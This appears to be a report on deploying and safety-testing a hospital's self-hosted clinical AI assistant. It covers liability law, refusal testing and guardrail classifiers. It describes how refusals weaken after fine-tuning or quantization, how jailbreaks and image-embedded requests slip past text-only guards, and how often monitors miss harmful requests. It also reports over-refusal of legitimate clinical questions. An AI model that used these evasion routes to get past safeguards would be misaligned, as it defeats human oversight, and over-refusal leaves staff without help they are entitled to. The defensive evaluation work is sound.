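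The vendor might reply that the wrong dose was information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In *KRONE*, a 2021 case under the previous directive, the Court of Justice held that a newspaper containing incorrect health advice was not a defective product. The family could answer that a newspaper prints what an author wrote, while the assistant produced the wrong dose itself when a nurse used it as intended. The family's argument seems stronger because the directive explicitly covers AI systems, but no court has yet applied the new rules.

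A hospital that builds its own assistant has no vendor to share the liability. The directive counts anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer, but it covers putting the product into service only in the course of a commercial activity. A publicly funded hospital might argue that treating patients is not commercial. A similar argument failed under the old directive in *Veedfald* (2001). A Danish hospital had flushed a donor kidney with a defective fluid from a public hospital's own pharmacy, which made the kidney unusable. The Court of Justice held that the hospital's owner was not exempt just because the hospital was publicly funded and the patient paid nothing. The new directive is worded differently, but a hospital would be unwise to assume it is exempt. It can also be liable for negligent care under national law.

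Fine-tuning can shift liability too. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. Whether a modification is substantial depends on how it affects the product's purpose, performance and risks, so there is no minimum amount of computation. A hospital that fine-tuned a purchased assistant could use far less computation than the AI Act's one-third threshold and still be liable as a manufacturer.

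One advantage of buying an assistant is that a vendor that can still update it may be liable for a defect caused by failing to supply a necessary safety update. The vendor therefore has a financial reason to contain or repair the dosing error, while the developer of freely released weights may not.

### State laws and federal review in the United States

Three US states have passed laws aimed at the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million is a large frontier developer and must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

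New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers (2026) in *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

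None of these laws targets hospitals, small companies that fine-tune models or typical makers of guard models. They also don't settle who compensates a patient after an ordinary error. That depends on negligence law, which requires a hospital to take reasonable care, and on each state's product liability law. It is unsettled whether an AI system counts as a product under those state laws.

One early ruling suggests how a court might treat the developer of a model inside someone else's product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the app's design proceed, including one against Google as the maker of a component. The judge allowed that claim because the mother had plausibly alleged that Google took a substantial part in integrating its model into the app.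 The ruling decided only that the case could continue. A developer that publishes weights and never hears from the hospital could argue that, unlike Google, it took no part in integrating them.

Sector rules add duties for particular uses. Federal law excludes some software that supports clinicians from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. In California, a hospital that uses generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information, such as in discharge letters, must say so and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message.

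The federal debate is about whether the government should examine powerful models before release. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice. One reason is that the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models, which returned on 1 July.

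The government could not have withdrawn those models in the same way if the weights had been public, which is the main argument for reviewing open-weight models before release. The main argument against is that a US review would do little about models released abroad, including the Chinese ones already widely used. If review delayed American releases, a hospital could download a Chinese model instead. Both arguments have force. Review could catch a dangerous American model, but the hospital would still need to test whatever it downloads.

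### Whether any rule asks for evidence about the whole stack

Most of these rules require evidence about the model or the developer. The EU's duties for systemic-risk models require tests of the model, and US state laws concern the developer's own frameworks, incidents and audits. None of this evidence would show the hospital whether its classifiers catch the requests that the model fails to refuse.

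The EU's new ban on systems that produce sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material comes closer. It applies to systems intended to produce such material, and to systems that can foreseeably produce it and lack adequate safeguards. The European Parliament and Council list refusal training, guardrails at the time of use, content filters and ways to detect abuse as examples of safeguards. To be adequate, safeguards must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. This standard applies to the safeguards' combined effect, so strong filters could make up for weak refusals. However, it appears in a recital, which guides how courts read the law but is not binding. It also covers only one kind of harm, and the hospital's assistant cannot produce images.

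The high-risk rules will cover more kinds of harm. Because they apply to the system, the provider will have to test the assistant with its classifiers in place and show that it is accurate and robust enough for its purpose. But the rules do not require a joint miss rate or any other measure of whether the layers miss the same requests. A hospital could test the finished assistant and comply without knowing which layer stopped each harmful request or what would get through if one layer failed.

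After an injury, the product liability directive lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has made a plausible case. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can try to rebut this presumption. For the hospital's self-built assistant, the relevant evidence would include the test in which 1 harmful request in 100 got past every layer, and the record of what managers did about it. If the hospital had tested each layer only on its own, it would have little evidence of how likely the whole stack was to stop the answer that injured the patient.

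## Testing what the model refuses by itself

The hospital starts its evaluation of the whole stack with the model, because the classifiers matter most for the requests the model would answer. In the first test, the safety team sent 100 harmful requests straight to the model, once each, and it refused 90. That result doesn't show whether the model would refuse the same 90 if they were sent again, or after the IT department compressed it to fit a smaller server.

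### How developers train refusals

A model learns to refuse after pretraining. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which the developer fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. Each example adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to refuse similar requests. This training does not remove the facts that a harmful answer would contain, many of which the model needs for harmless answers.

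As a side effect of the method, the model can learn to refuse harmless requests because they share words with harmful ones. If most of the training examples that mentioned overdoses ended in a refusal, the model may refuse to help a nurse treat one.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, found that models whose refusals had weakened after fine-tuning still had internal activity that distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. They fitted a simple classifier to the internal activity of eight open-weight models to tell the two kinds of request apart, then applied it unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. Using the activity at the end of each request, the classifier still sorted at least 97.7% of requests correctly in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests.

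Refusal also seems to depend heavily on particular parts of the network. In *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026), researchers copied weights from models trained to refuse into matching models without that training. Blocks in the middle of the network contributed disproportionately to refusal, and copying more blocks sometimes reduced refusals. This helps explain why changing the weights for an unrelated purpose can accidentally damage refusals.

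### Removing the knowledge instead

The reason to remove dangerous material from the training data is that a model cannot reveal what it never learned, even if a refusal fails. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) is the source of the tenfold advantage that the UK AI Security Institute and its partners found for filtering. Its researchers tried hostile fine-tuning of up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Filtering does not always work, though. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which one version was ineffective for gpt-oss.

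*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with training the model to be worse at predicting the unwanted text. The resulting billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning to catch up with an unfiltered model as one with filtering alone did. The unwanted text was medical research, which a hospital would want its model to know.

Moonshot AI removed hacking data from both the text and the practice environments it used to develop Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). On the company's in-house test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. If the score is the share of tasks completed, the model failed twice as often as that version (19% against 9.5%) but still completed about four tasks in five. It also scored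 higher than its predecessor.

The test measures ability, so it cannot show which requests the model would refuse or how much fine-tuning it would take to restore the missing 9.5 points. And since K3.1 Pro builds on Kimi K3, the comparison is weak evidence of what Moonshot could have achieved by filtering from the start of pretraining. K3.1 Pro still had plenty of ability. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks built for testing hacking skills.

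For its most likely misuses, which draw on medical knowledge, the hospital still has to rely on refusals and guardrails.

### The test, step by step

1. Set up a test copy identical to the one that staff will use. It needs the same weights, fine-tuning, compression and software, the same system prompt (the hospital's standing instructions to the model) and the same interface.
2. Switch off both classifiers on the test copy, and check that they are off. Otherwise the team may count a blocked request as a refusal.
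3. Send each harmful request several times, in more than one wording, since wording can change the result. Let every answer run to its full length.
4. Grade each answer by whether it gives the harmful help requested.
5. Send harmless requests to the same copy and count the refusals. Include some that mention overdoses, opioids or self-harm for good clinical reasons.
6. Run the same requests on the developer's original weights, to find out what the hospital's own changes have done.

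Small settings, such as the message format and reasoning effort, also belong in the first step. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on its own format for marking who wrote each message, and says that using it properly is critical to getting the best from the models. Deployers can also set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high in the system prompt. If the hospital chooses low for faster answers, a test at high would cover a different configuration from the one it uses.

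### What fine-tuning and compression do to refusals

Cao and colleagues ran 138 fine-tunes on harmless data, and 84 of them raised compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 percentage points. General and coding instructions usually weakened refusals, while maths problems and medical exam questions mostly did not. The ranges below are for a light form of fine-tuning on 1,600 examples.

| Model | Harmful requests answered before | After general or coding instructions | After maths or medical exam questions |
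|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% | 21.9–28.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | 0.3–1.0% |

The hospital's 10,000 discharge letters don't clearly belong to either group. They are medical and narrow, like the exam questions, but they also teach the model to produce whatever document someone asks for. Narrow data is not always safe. Fine-tuning on maths problems raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points in another of the models, OLMo-2-13B. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports a substantial loss of safety after fine-tuning on the same maths problems, including in Llama-3.1-8B, which had barely changed in the other study.

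Repeating the same fine-tuning can give a different result. Cao and colleagues ran each combination of model and data three times, changing only the random seed, and harmful compliance differed by up to 26 points between runs. If the hospital retrains its model next year, even on the same letters, it will have to repeat the test.

Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely. A 4-bit copy rounds each weight to one of 16 values and takes up about a quarter of the space. Teams often check only whether such a copy still writes good answers. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested this check on 51 combinations of model and format, with models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine of them, answer quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine were among the 11 copies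 made with AWQ or GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods.

Compression can also make a model refuse more. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested Llama-3.2-3B on 400 requests written to get around refusals. The original complied with 45.0% and the 4-bit copy with 34.8%, but the copy also refused more harmless requests written in a similar style. In a different test, however, a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful text for 24.2% of requests, compared with 18.0% for the original. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

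Kaya's method suits a hospital comparing its own copy with the original. The two versions of Llama got different verdicts on 67 of the 400 requests. Only the original complied in 54 of these cases, and only the copy did in 13. The net difference of 41 requests accounts for the fall of about 10 points in compliance. If compression had made no difference, the 67 cases would have split roughly evenly, and a split this uneven is very unlikely to be chance. A few changed verdicts would have meant little by themselves, because in another of Kaya's tests, gentler, 8-bit compression changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of requests while leaving the overall rates almost the same.

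Most of these models are far smaller than one a hospital group might run, so the effects may differ in size on the larger model. Choosing a model that is already compressed can also remove part of the problem. OpenAI did its later training of gpt-oss with over 90% of the weights compressed to about four bits each, so a hospital that runs the published files adds no compression of its own.

### Asking more than once

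A model usually picks each word partly at random. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely word. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models at four temperatures, with five random seeds each. Depending on the model, the verdict on 18% to 28% of the requests varied between runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen recommends one sample per request at temperature zero, three at a low temperature and more at higher ones.

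That many samples will usually establish a model's typical response, but can easily miss a request that it answers once in 200 tries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. The model answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it always chose the most likely next word. With 10,000 answers sampled for each request at temperature 1, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

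Few hospital users would repeat a request 10,000 times, but 20 attempts are plausible. If a request has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer each time, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. The team should sample many more responses to the requests that could do the most damage.

Angell and colleagues also found a way to estimate rare failures with fewer samples. They sample from an altered copy of the model that fails more often, then correct for the alteration. If the altered copy is 1,000 times more likely than the real model to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. A hospital would need specialist help to do this and would have to keep the altered copy secure.

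### Grading the answers

Searching answers for phrases such as "I can't help" is quick but unreliable, because an answer can open with an apology and then give the harmful help. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a detector of this type labelled fewer than 1% of answers unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones.

Many teams therefore use another AI model as a judge, which has its own problems. Kaya's AI judge marked 21.1% of one model's answers as harmful, while human labelers marked 38.3%. Much of the gap came from answers that the test cut off just as the model began to comply. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) compared six AI judges and found them more reliable on overt harms such as violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance.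 Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out by marking most of the advice unsafe. AI judges may well have similar trouble with medical advice, so a hospital should not rely on one alone to decide whether an answer about a dose is dangerous.

A judge can also refuse to score an answer. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which describes a Portuguese-language model, reports that its judge, Claude, would not score two of the six safety questions, whatever the answer. The average had covered only the other four, with no indication that two were missing. The hospital should count such cases and have a person grade them. Two pharmacists should also grade every answer on which the judge's verdict differs between the original model and the hospital's copy, plus a random selection of the rest. They should not know which version wrote each answer.

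### What no failures in 300 trials can show

Suppose the hospital tries a different model on 300 new harmful requests and it refuses them all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a refusal on one independent trial is 1 − p, and the chance of 300 refusals in a row is (1 − p)^300. To find the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence, the team sets this equal to 0.05:

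(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

When a test produces no failures, the upper limit on the true failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials. If the true rate were higher than this limit, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

This rate applies only to harmful requests, and most of the hospital's traffic is harmless. If 50 of its 100,000 daily requests were harmful and all of them reached the model, a 1% failure rate would mean one harmful answer every two days on average. The hospital's original result of 10 failures in 100 is similarly imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 18%.

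The calculation also depends on the trials being independent. The team could reach 300 by sending 30 requests ten times each, but if the model treats a given request the same way every time, the test has only 30 independent trials and the limit rises to about 10%. Repeats are useful for checking how consistently the model handles one request, but the team needs a wider variety of requests to test how it handles the subject.

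### Why one team's requests are not a random sample

The 1% limit applies to real use only if the 300 requests are a random sample of the harmful requests the assistant will receive. Nobody can draw that sample before launch. A safety team writes down the misuses it can think of, probably in full sentences and correct English. But a clerk may type half a question in abbreviations, and a thief who works in the pharmacy may know a weakness in the stock system unknown to the team. People who want a harmful answer also change their requests until something works, so the whole stack needs a separate test.

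A team could also change its overall result a good deal just by writing more requests about one subject. Larsen counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers got the same verdict. By that measure, 89% of the 112 requests about copyright were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. A team should therefore report each subject separately. It should also give the number of requests, because small groups prove little. Even with zero failures in 15 independent trials, a true failure rate of up to 18% is plausible.

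The hospital can reduce the problem by asking ward nurses, pharmacists, security staff and people who write in other languages to write test requests independently. If the model fails on 2% of the safety team's requests and 12% of the pharmacists', the team has probably missed something the pharmacists know. Adding writers broadens the test but does not make the requests a random sample.

### What to record and what to ask the developer

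A developer measures its published refusal rate on its own copy of the model, with its own requests, settings and judge. If it tested through its online service, filters may have stopped some of the requests. Even an accurate rate for plain requests can be a poor guide to how the model responds to hostile users. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% under a simple manipulation.

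The hospital should keep enough detail for someone else to repeat its own test:

- the model's version and a digital fingerprint of its files, with any fine-tuning or compression
- the software version, system prompt, message format, temperature and reasoning effort
- every request, who wrote it, its subject and how many times the team sent it
- every answer and verdict, who or what graded it, and each case that the judge refused to score
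- failures on harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones, by subject, with the range of true rates that each result allows

The head of digital services should also ask the developer these questions. Did it test the published weights, in the same compressed form, with all filters off? What system prompt and settings did it use? How many requests did it send on each subject, how many times did it send each one, and in which languages? Who graded the answers, and how often did people disagree with an AI judge? How often did the model refuse harmless medical questions? What did the developer remove from the training data, and has it tested whether fine-tuning brings that knowledge back?

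If the developer does not reply, the hospital can still use the published rate to decide which models to test, but only its own results apply to the copy on its servers.

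## Choosing and placing input and output classifiers

In its first test, the hospital's model answered 10 of 100 harmful requests. The classifiers around it need to stop as many of those as possible without blocking nurses' ordinary questions. Guardrails differ in how they classify text, what text they receive and how much computing they need.

### How each kind of guardrail works

The simplest guardrail is a fixed rule. A rule can find a ten-digit patient number in an answer that should not contain one, and it takes almost no computing. Rules work well for text with a fixed form but badly when the decision depends on meaning, so a rule against the word "overdose" would also block questions from a nurse treating an overdose patient.

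Some rules rely on a statistic instead of a word list. A perplexity filter, for example, blocks text that a language model rates as improbable, because some attacks look like gibberish. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven defences on six older open-weight models. The perplexity filter raised the share of ordinary requests the models refused from under 3% to between 43% and 45%, and reduced the share of unsafe requests they accepted by at most 3.5 percentage points. The paper still recommends such rules as a default for general-purpose assistants, because they add little overhead and hardly affected exam scores, but a hospital could not use an assistant that refused over 40% of ordinary requests.

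Fine-tuned guard models, such as Llama Guard, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, learn from labelled examples. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes training on 1.19 million examples, many of them labelled by a vote among other Qwen models. The training data included pairs of requests with similar wording but different meanings, so that the guard would not treat a common verb as a sign of danger. Qwen3Guard labels text as safe, unsafe or controversial. Controversial text counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

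The hospital gets whatever categories the guard's maker chose. Qwen3Guard's include stealing, self-harm and unauthorised disclosure of medical records, which are all relevant to a ward. But the hospital would probably have to retrain the guard to make it reliably let clinical staff ask about fatal doses.

A guard model also has to process every text separately. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) measured about 32 milliseconds per case for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. At that speed, checking the question and answer in 100,000 exchanges a day would take under two hours of computing, though long discharge letters would take longer.

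By contrast, gpt-oss-safeguard reasons about how the deployer's policy applies to each text before classifying it. If the chief pharmacist decides that only certain wards may ask about opioid stock levels, the hospital can edit the policy the same afternoon. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends this approach for new or subtle harms and for deployers with too few examples to train a classifier. Both conditions probably apply to requests for help stealing opioids from a ward.

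OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than reasoning over every text, which also takes a lot of time and computing. In some of OpenAI's recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computing.

Self-hosting lets the hospital use a fourth kind, the probe, because it can read the model's internal activity, or activations. A probe is a small classifier that recognises harmful text from these activations, like the one Cao and colleagues used. The model computes the activations anyway as it processes text, so the probe adds very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that Google DeepMind's best probes for hacking requests were about as accurate as a classifier made by prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

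Probes can still slow a service down. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) ran a probe with a model spread over four graphics processors. With 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced output by 4.8% and raised the median wait for the first word from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving the probe to a fifth processor cut the output loss to 0.6%.

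In long sessions with tool use, this probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3 acting as a text classifier, with both set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions. But on single requests, text classifiers did better when false alarms had to be rare. At the strictest setting, the probe caught 67.6% of harmful requests and flagged 2.0% of harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 57.6% and flagged only 0.13%. If those rates held for the hospital's traffic, the probe would stop about 2,000 harmless questions a day and Kimi K3 about 130.

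A probe also works only for the model and the harms it was trained on. Alfano and colleagues used more than a million labelled passages, and accuracy was still improving when they ran out of data. The hospital has no such collection. A probe might still work after some fine-tuning of the hospital's model, as Cao and colleagues' did, but not after a switch to another model.

A probe's design also affects how many attacks it misses. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, a simple probe that averaged over the whole text missed 99% of attacks in very long inputs, while the design they selected missed 3%. A probe takes little compute only when it runs on text the model is already processing, so checking last month's log with a new probe would mean running the whole log through the model again.

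### Running a cheap check first

A deployer can run a fast check on everything and a slower check on doubtful cases. Kramár and colleagues used a probe to classify the clear cases and sent the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made slightly fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a similar arrangement at Anthropic for requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A probe screens every exchange, and a probe combined with a separate classifier examines the suspicious ones. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, while an earlier system had refused 0.38%. At the hospital's volume, those rates would amount to 50 and 380 exchanges a day. The hospital should expect more false alarms than this, because nurses' questions about overdoses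 resemble harmful requests far more than most people's questions resemble requests for weapons.

The hospital could reasonably run a small trained guard on everything, and run gpt-oss-safeguard with the hospital's own policy on what the small guard flags. The small guard should flag generously, because if it passes a request about stealing opioids, gpt-oss-safeguard never checks that request against the policy that forbids it. In one of Anthropic's versions, about 10% of traffic went on to the slower classifier. At that rate, gpt-oss-safeguard would check about 10,000 of the hospital's requests a day instead of 100,000.

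### Before the model, after it or before an action

| Position | What the check receives | What it cannot take into account | What a block prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | The question, with any context the hospital sends | The answer, and any documents the system looks up later | Any answer at all, and the cost of writing one |
| After the model | The draft answer, preferably with the question | What the user will do with the answer | The answer reaching the user |
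| Before a tool runs | The request, the steps so far and the proposed action | What the action will turn out to do | The action |

An output classifier that receives only the answer can miss harm that depends on the question. "Yes, twelve of them would be enough" could refer to chairs or to an overdose of tablets. Anthropic therefore replaced its separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the conversation. The new classifier cost about 50% more to run, but testers found fewer serious failures per attempt. Measuring how much an output check adds against hostile users of the hospital's assistant requires testing the whole stack.

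If staff watch the answer appear word by word, a classifier that checks only the complete answer will flag a problem after they have read the beginning. The hospital can hold back the answer until the check is complete, which adds delay, or use a guard that scores text as the model writes it. Qwen3Guard has a streaming version that does this, though its makers say it is modestly less accurate.

Checks on proposed actions matter when a model can use tools, for example to send messages or change files. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard trained for this purpose and compares it with ordinary text guards using F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if a guard catches most harmful cases and raises few false alarms. On one test of single actions, StepGuard scored 93.0, Llama Guard 3 scored 26.1 and Qwen3Guard scored 0. On another, both text guards slightly outscored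 StepGuard. Text guards can therefore recognise some dangerous actions but miss other kinds almost completely.

Action checks can also block useful work. In two simulated workplaces, StepGuard cut successful attacks by 77.3% on average, and the agents' completion of harmless tasks fell by only 2.8 percentage points. On a harder test, completion fell from 70.9% to 52.8%. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the best guard judged 79.9% of actions correctly. If the hospital let its assistant order drugs, a guard that misjudged about one action in five would be a poor substitute for a pharmacy system that requires a pharmacist to approve each order.

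The same guard can behave quite differently depending on where it is placed. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that act in physical settings, tested Llama Guard at the perception and planning stages. Llama Guard raised false alarms in 2.7% of cases at perception and 18.4% at planning. The hospital should therefore test its guard separately on questions and on answers, and set a separate threshold for each.

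### What benchmark scores leave out

Developers' own scores can overstate a guard's performance even when every figure is accurate. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives its 8-billion-parameter model an average F1 of 90.0 on seven English request-classification tests, ahead of two other guards, WildGuard at 85.8 and PolyGuard at 87.0. But that average uses the better of strict and loose mode on each test, whereas a deployer has to choose one mode in advance. Averaging the same results for either mode alone gives about 86, level with WildGuard and slightly below PolyGuard.

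Independent tests have produced lower figures. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) built GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 samples from nine public datasets. Three AI models labelled each sample, and people decided the 12,327 cases on which the models disagreed. The best guard without further training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, correctly classified 77.0% of samples as safe or unsafe. Larger guards were not always better. The 2-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, classified 68.1% correctly, compared with 52.1% for the 27-billion-parameter version.

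After fine-tuning on GuardZoo's training data, the guards reached 87% to 89%. But when Mo and colleagues tested four of these guards on two datasets they had kept out of training, F1 on unsafe samples fell from about 91 to between 37 and 66. Accuracy was still 81% to 85%, because most samples were safe and a guard could score well by passing nearly everything. For the hospital, where almost every request is harmless, accuracy would be even less informative.

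*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three guards on 13 datasets at Microsoft. On average, Qwen3Guard-8B missed 46% of harmful inputs and gpt-oss-safeguard-20B missed 49%, with false-positive rates of 7% and 6%. Several of the datasets contain prompt injection (instructions planted in a document or web page for the model to follow), which many content guards do not cover. The averages may therefore overstate how much these guards would miss in a hospital that is mainly worried about what staff type. They would be more relevant if the hospital's assistant searched the web.

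False-positive rates also depend heavily on the subject. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3 flagged at most 0.25% of requests in five harmless datasets. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of defences, adding Llama Guard barely changed three models' scores on maths exam questions but cut their accuracy on health questions from 42–53% to 14–15%. The researchers don't explain the drop, and exam questions differ from those a nurse would ask. Still, the result is a good reason to test any guard on several thousand of the hospital's own harmless questions before relying on a low false-positive rate measured on general conversation.

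### Setting the threshold

Many guards score each text and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold the deployer chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones.

The hospital's input classifier caught 80 of the 100 requests the safety team wrote, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Given the results on unfamiliar datasets, it would be safer to plan for a recall of 50% in real use. Suppose again that 50 of the 100,000 daily requests are harmful:

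- Harmful requests flagged: 50 × 0.50 = 25
- Harmless requests flagged: 99,950 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000
- Share of flags that are right: 25 ÷ 1,025 ≈ 2.4%, or about one in 41

Most flags are wrong because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by about 2,000 to one, so even a small false-positive rate produces more false flags than there are harmful requests. Even if the guard caught every harmful request, only about one flag in 21 would be correct. Lowering the false-positive rate helps much more, as these invented settings for one guard show.

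| Setting | False-positive rate | Recall | Harmless requests flagged a day | Harmful requests flagged a day | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 5% | 70% | About 5,000 | 35 | About 1 in 144 |
| Middle threshold | 1% | 50% | About 1,000 | 25 | About 1 in 41 |
| High threshold | 0.1% | 30% | About 100 | 15 | About 1 in 8 |

The best threshold depends on what a flag does. If it blocks the question, the high threshold may be the only one ward staff will tolerate. If it sends the question to a slower guard, the low threshold may be practical, because a false alarm adds only a few seconds of computing. Suppose the hospital uses the middle threshold, and the slower guard confirms 80% of the harmful requests it receives and clears 95% of the harmless ones. That leaves 20 harmful requests and 50 harmless ones flagged, so two in seven of the remaining flags are correct.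 This assumes that the slower guard does as well on requests the faster one misclassified, which the hospital would have to test.

A deployer can also choose thresholds by weighting each kind of error by how serious it is. Kramár and colleagues treated a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as serious as a missed attack and 25 times as serious as a false alarm on a harmless question about cybersecurity. These weights may suit a service with many kinds of user, few of whom ask about security. The hospital should not copy the 25-to-1 ratio, because many of its nurses' questions are harmless but look dangerous.

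The threshold needs checking on real traffic because the false-positive rate can change with the kind of request. At one setting, Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions but 5.73% of harmless requests about cybersecurity. The hospital might find a much higher false-positive rate in its poisons unit than in its billing office. Long conversations also make a false alarm more likely. If each question has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a nurse who asks ten questions has about a 10% chance of at least one interruption.

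### Which layer produced the refusal

When a protected assistant refuses a harmful request, the refusal may come from the guardrail or the model. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measures each one's share of refusals. If the guard blocked a request, the system returned a fixed message and never sent the request to the model, so no request could count as both a guard block and a model refusal. The researchers counted exact copies of the fixed message as guard blocks, then used an AI judge to count refusals among the model's own answers. The guard's share is its blocks divided by all refusals.

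The main comparison used the text-only guard WildGuard with two open-weight models that accept both text and images. Each test had 100 harmful requests.

| What the guard received | Guard blocks per 100 requests | Model refusals per 100 requests | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
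| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The 99% result cannot occur in deployment because an attacker who disguises a request does not also send the guard a plain copy. The researchers had the plain version because they started from it when preparing the test. Other evaluators could easily give a guard the plain version by accident, since some test software stores both versions side by side. Zhang and colleagues examined released code and found that risk in several places, but found no other published result that it had inflated. A hospital comparing guards should ask the maker exactly what text the guard received in its tests.

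The image result came from a simpler experiment that did not disguise the requests. When the requests were sent as text, WildGuard blocked all 100 and Llama Guard 3 blocked 81. When the same words were sent as an image, both guards passed every request, along with every harmless image, because the system gave them only the accompanying text. GuardReasoner-VL, which can read images, blocked 99 of the 100 requests in each form.

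A model's own refusals can hide a gap like this. One model refused in 91 of 100 responses even though the text-only guard had blocked nothing. Attacks on another model, Pixtral-12B, succeeded about 60% of the time with or without a text-only guard, but only 2% of the time with the guard that could read images. A hospital that switched from a model like the first to one like Pixtral-12B could lose most of its protection without changing its guardrails.

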